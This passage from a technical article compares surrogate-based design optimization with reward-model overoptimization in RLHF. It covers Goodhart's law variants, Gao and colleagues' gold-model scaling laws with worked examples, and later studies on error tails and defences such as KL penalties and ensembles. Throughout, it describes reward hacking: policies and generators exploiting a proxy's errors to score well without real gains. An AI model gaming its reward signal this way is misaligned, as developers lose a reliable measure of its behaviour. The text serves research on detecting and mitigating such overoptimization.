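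| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Counterpart in surrogate-based design |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | The optimizer's curse |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A search that leaves the training data |
| Causal | Intervening breaks the link between proxy and goal | A surrogate that relies on a feature which only accompanies good performance |
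| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals works against the measure | None in the design itself |

The regressional variant applies exactly to surrogates, because Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this the easiest variant to overcome and suggests using Bayes' rule, which is the basis of the shrinkage correction. It also compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, which is almost literally true for a surrogate.

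Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failures into two types. In model insufficiency, a simple rule fits the observed region but misses terms that matter elsewhere, as the straight-line surrogate did in the first worked example. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. Wing stall is an aerodynamic example, because air follows the wing's surface at small angles but breaks away at larger ones. More precise data at small angles might reveal a curve that the surrogate missed, but would be of little help in predicting the stall.

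The causal variant of Goodhart's law applies to only some surrogates. If a simulator computes performance from only the surrogate's inputs, no hidden factor can influence both the inputs and performance. If two inputs always change together in the training data, the surrogate may still credit the wrong one, but this matters only when the optimizer changes one without the other, which takes the search outside the data. Surrogates trained on historical records are at greater risk because the records may omit variables that affect performance. Suppose that cars with flush door handles also tend to have smooth underbodies, which the records omit. Choosing existing cars with flush handles would find cars with low drag, but fitting flush handles to another car would hardly reduce its drag.

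Adversarial failures require a second agent with its own goals, and neither a wing nor the optimizer is one. The optimizer may use the same gradient calculation as someone attacking an image classifier, but it maximizes the score that the designer gave it. People can still cause adversarial failures. For example, a supplier whose payment depends on a customer's surrogate could tune a component to exploit the surrogate's errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call such incentive failures "cobra effects", after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

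Goodhart's law also covers more than surrogate exploitation, because a simulation is itself a proxy for the built object and a written objective is a proxy for what the designer wants.

### Gao's experiment with a "gold" model

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of responses from a language model and ask which is better. They train a network to give the preferred response in each pair a higher score, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and call the language model the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, even a reward model trained almost perfectly is at best correlated with how well the language model performs in use.

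Measuring this error takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. As they optimized each proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

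They used two optimizers. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the optimized policy's probability of producing response y. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy produces only the best 1% of the old policy's responses, in their old proportions, it is ln 100 = 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues define the distance as d = √KL and fit the gain in gold score with these curves:

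best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the optimizer and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Take illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. With n = 1,000, KL = 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d = 2.43 and R = 2.43 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 0.76. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

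| Responses, n | KL | Distance, d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 responses gives a worse result than choosing from ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at values up to 60,000. But they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves do not predict the gap between proxy and gold scores. The reinforcement-learning curve also fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

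Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so the same distance does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

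Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to regressional Goodhart, which they connect to α, and most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, which they connect to β. If the true values and errors are independent and normal, the shrinkage formula implies that the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, so the decline must have a cause other than regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues expect that cause to be mainly the move away from the training data, but they did not test this separately.

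### What later studies confirmed and revised

The rise and fall has also appeared outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

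Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the achievable gain. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is closely related to the optimizer's curse. Picking one of N equally likely designs has a KL of ln N, which turns σ√(2K) into σ√(2 ln N), the same form as the earlier bound on the expected overestimate. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and under the independence assumption they reveal nothing about any others. A neural surrogate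 does learn about designs near its training data, so this part does not transfer directly to design.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. But ln M reached 0.990, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. This is strong evidence that extra data bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, without training a policy or using human preferences.

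Reward-model researchers also distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the resulting policy, much as a surrogate's R² differs from how well it selects designs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that generate their evaluations as text, treats this distinction as already established.

### When does the true value collapse, and when does it level off?

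The outcome depends on how often large errors occur and which options have them. The rows below show what happens to the average true value of the selected options as the score threshold for selection rises without limit.

| Errors | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Independent of the true value, with light tails | Keeps rising, if true values have no upper limit |
| Independent, with much heavier tails than the true value | Falls back to the average of all options |
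| Light tails, but larger for mediocre options | Can level off |
| Heavy tails, and largest for the worst options | Can fall to its minimum |

In training a language model, developers often penalize KL divergence from the starting policy to keep the new policy close to it. Kwa and colleagues prove that this cannot guarantee a real improvement when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, and a new policy behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time but otherwise produces responses with errors above 10,000, which originally had a probability of 10⁻¹². The average score rises by about 10 or more, but the KL is only about 0.02, and 99.9% of the responses are no better than before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would have a KL of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, not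 that training finds them.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found little to exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for Gao's results, unless Gao's reward models had different tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the errors depended on the true value.

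In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options with true values outside the range from −1 to 1 have no error, while those inside it have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large positive error than from an exceptional one. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the range from −1 to 1, a higher true value still makes a high score more likely.) The errors average zero at every true value, so removing bias would not help.

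*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that, contrary to expectation, a lighter error tail can make true value collapse faster. In its example, the options with the lowest true values have the largest errors. At a score threshold of 100, the average true value is about 10⁻⁴ if the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x², and about 10⁻⁸ if it falls as 1/x⁴. By contrast, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that heavy tails caused the harm, in a simpler model without this link between error and true value.

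*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls a case "benign" when the proxy can no longer rank the top options but their average true value keeps rising. In the earlier example, true values have a standard deviation of 4 and independent errors have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between predicted and true values is 0.8 across all designs, but only 0.33 among designs with predictions more than 15 above the mean. These designs are good on average, but the surrogate is little help in choosing the best one.

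If true values and errors are jointly normal, even if they are correlated, the expected true value is a linear function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases. For that to happen, the relationship must change during the search, as it does for the linear surrogate, whose error keeps growing after the true value peaks.

### How the two settings differ

| | Surrogate-based design | Reward models |
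|---|---|---|
| What serves as truth | A simulation or experiment | Human judgement |
| Typical training data | Measured performance | Choices between pairs of responses |
| Cost of consulting the truth | From half a second for an airfoil in XFOIL to 90 core-hours for the ShapeBench car | People's time, for many judgements |
| What anchors the search | The training designs | The initial policy |
| What the optimizer produces | One design or a short list | A policy that responds to every prompt |

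One simulation is enough to measure the prediction gap of a finished design. A policy's gap varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers must sample many prompts and average the results. That average can hide bad failures on a few prompts, whereas a designer who builds one wing is affected by the full error in the prediction for that wing.

Reward scores also have no natural zero or unit. Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale theirs before comparing proxies with the gold model, whereas drag from a surrogate and a CFD solver is measured in counts. Choosing between options requires only their order. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best in every possible list if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε.

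KL divergence can measure how far training against a reward model has moved a policy, because the anchor is the initial policy, which is a probability distribution. In design optimization, the anchor is a set of training designs, which is not a distribution over all possible designs, and the KL divergence of a single design from any smooth distribution is infinite. Designers therefore use other measures, such as the distance to the nearest training designs.

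Gao's experiment resembles engineering design more closely than ordinary RLHF does. The gold model, like a fast simulator, always returns the same score for the same input and takes little compute to run. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't capture the mismatch between people's labels and what people want. Similarly, checking a design against a simulation doesn't reveal the simulation's own errors.

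### Shared defences and a missing experiment

The KL penalty used to fine-tune language models is now also used in design. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) trained a protein generator to raise the predicted stability of its designs and scored them with a separate evaluation model. Removing the KL penalty raised the average prediction of the model that guided training from 0.70 to 0.83, but raised the evaluation model's only from 1.095 to 1.108, which is within the variation between runs. Almost all the extra gain was therefore specific to the model that guided training. The evaluation model is also learned, so the proteins' real stability remains unknown.

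*OLEDLM* (2026) applied the same penalty to a generator of molecules for light-emitting displays. Without that penalty, the molecules matched one target property best, but only 84% of them were distinct. A separate test, which removed the penalty for invalid molecules, shows exploitation more directly. The generator sometimes produced text that described no possible molecule but still received a favourable prediction, and only 88.5% of its output was valid.

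The KL penalty may do no more than stop the search early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

Both fields also combine several models to detect unreliable scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this helps with reward models, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends it as a practical way to estimate their uncertainty. The "pessimistic" corrections that Aouad and colleagues mention resemble conservative surrogates.

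Collecting new human comparisons during training is the counterpart of infill. Gao and colleagues calculate its effect by dividing a search of distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so retraining adds βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.11βd. The formula cannot hold for very large k, because it would make the gain unlimited.

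No study appears to have fitted Gao's curves to design data, although the airfoil searches by Yang and colleagues showed the same qualitative pattern. A good fit alone would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because most smooth functions look roughly quadratic over a short range. In the first worked example, moving a distance d from x = 0.4 changes the true value by exactly d(0.8 − 4d), which has the form of the best-of-n curve only because the true function is quadratic.

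A better test would repeat Gao's check at large n. Researchers would fit the coefficients to the early part of a design search, predict the verified values later in the search, and then run the simulations to check those predictions. Protein and molecule generators would be the easiest place to start because they have an initial model from which to measure KL.
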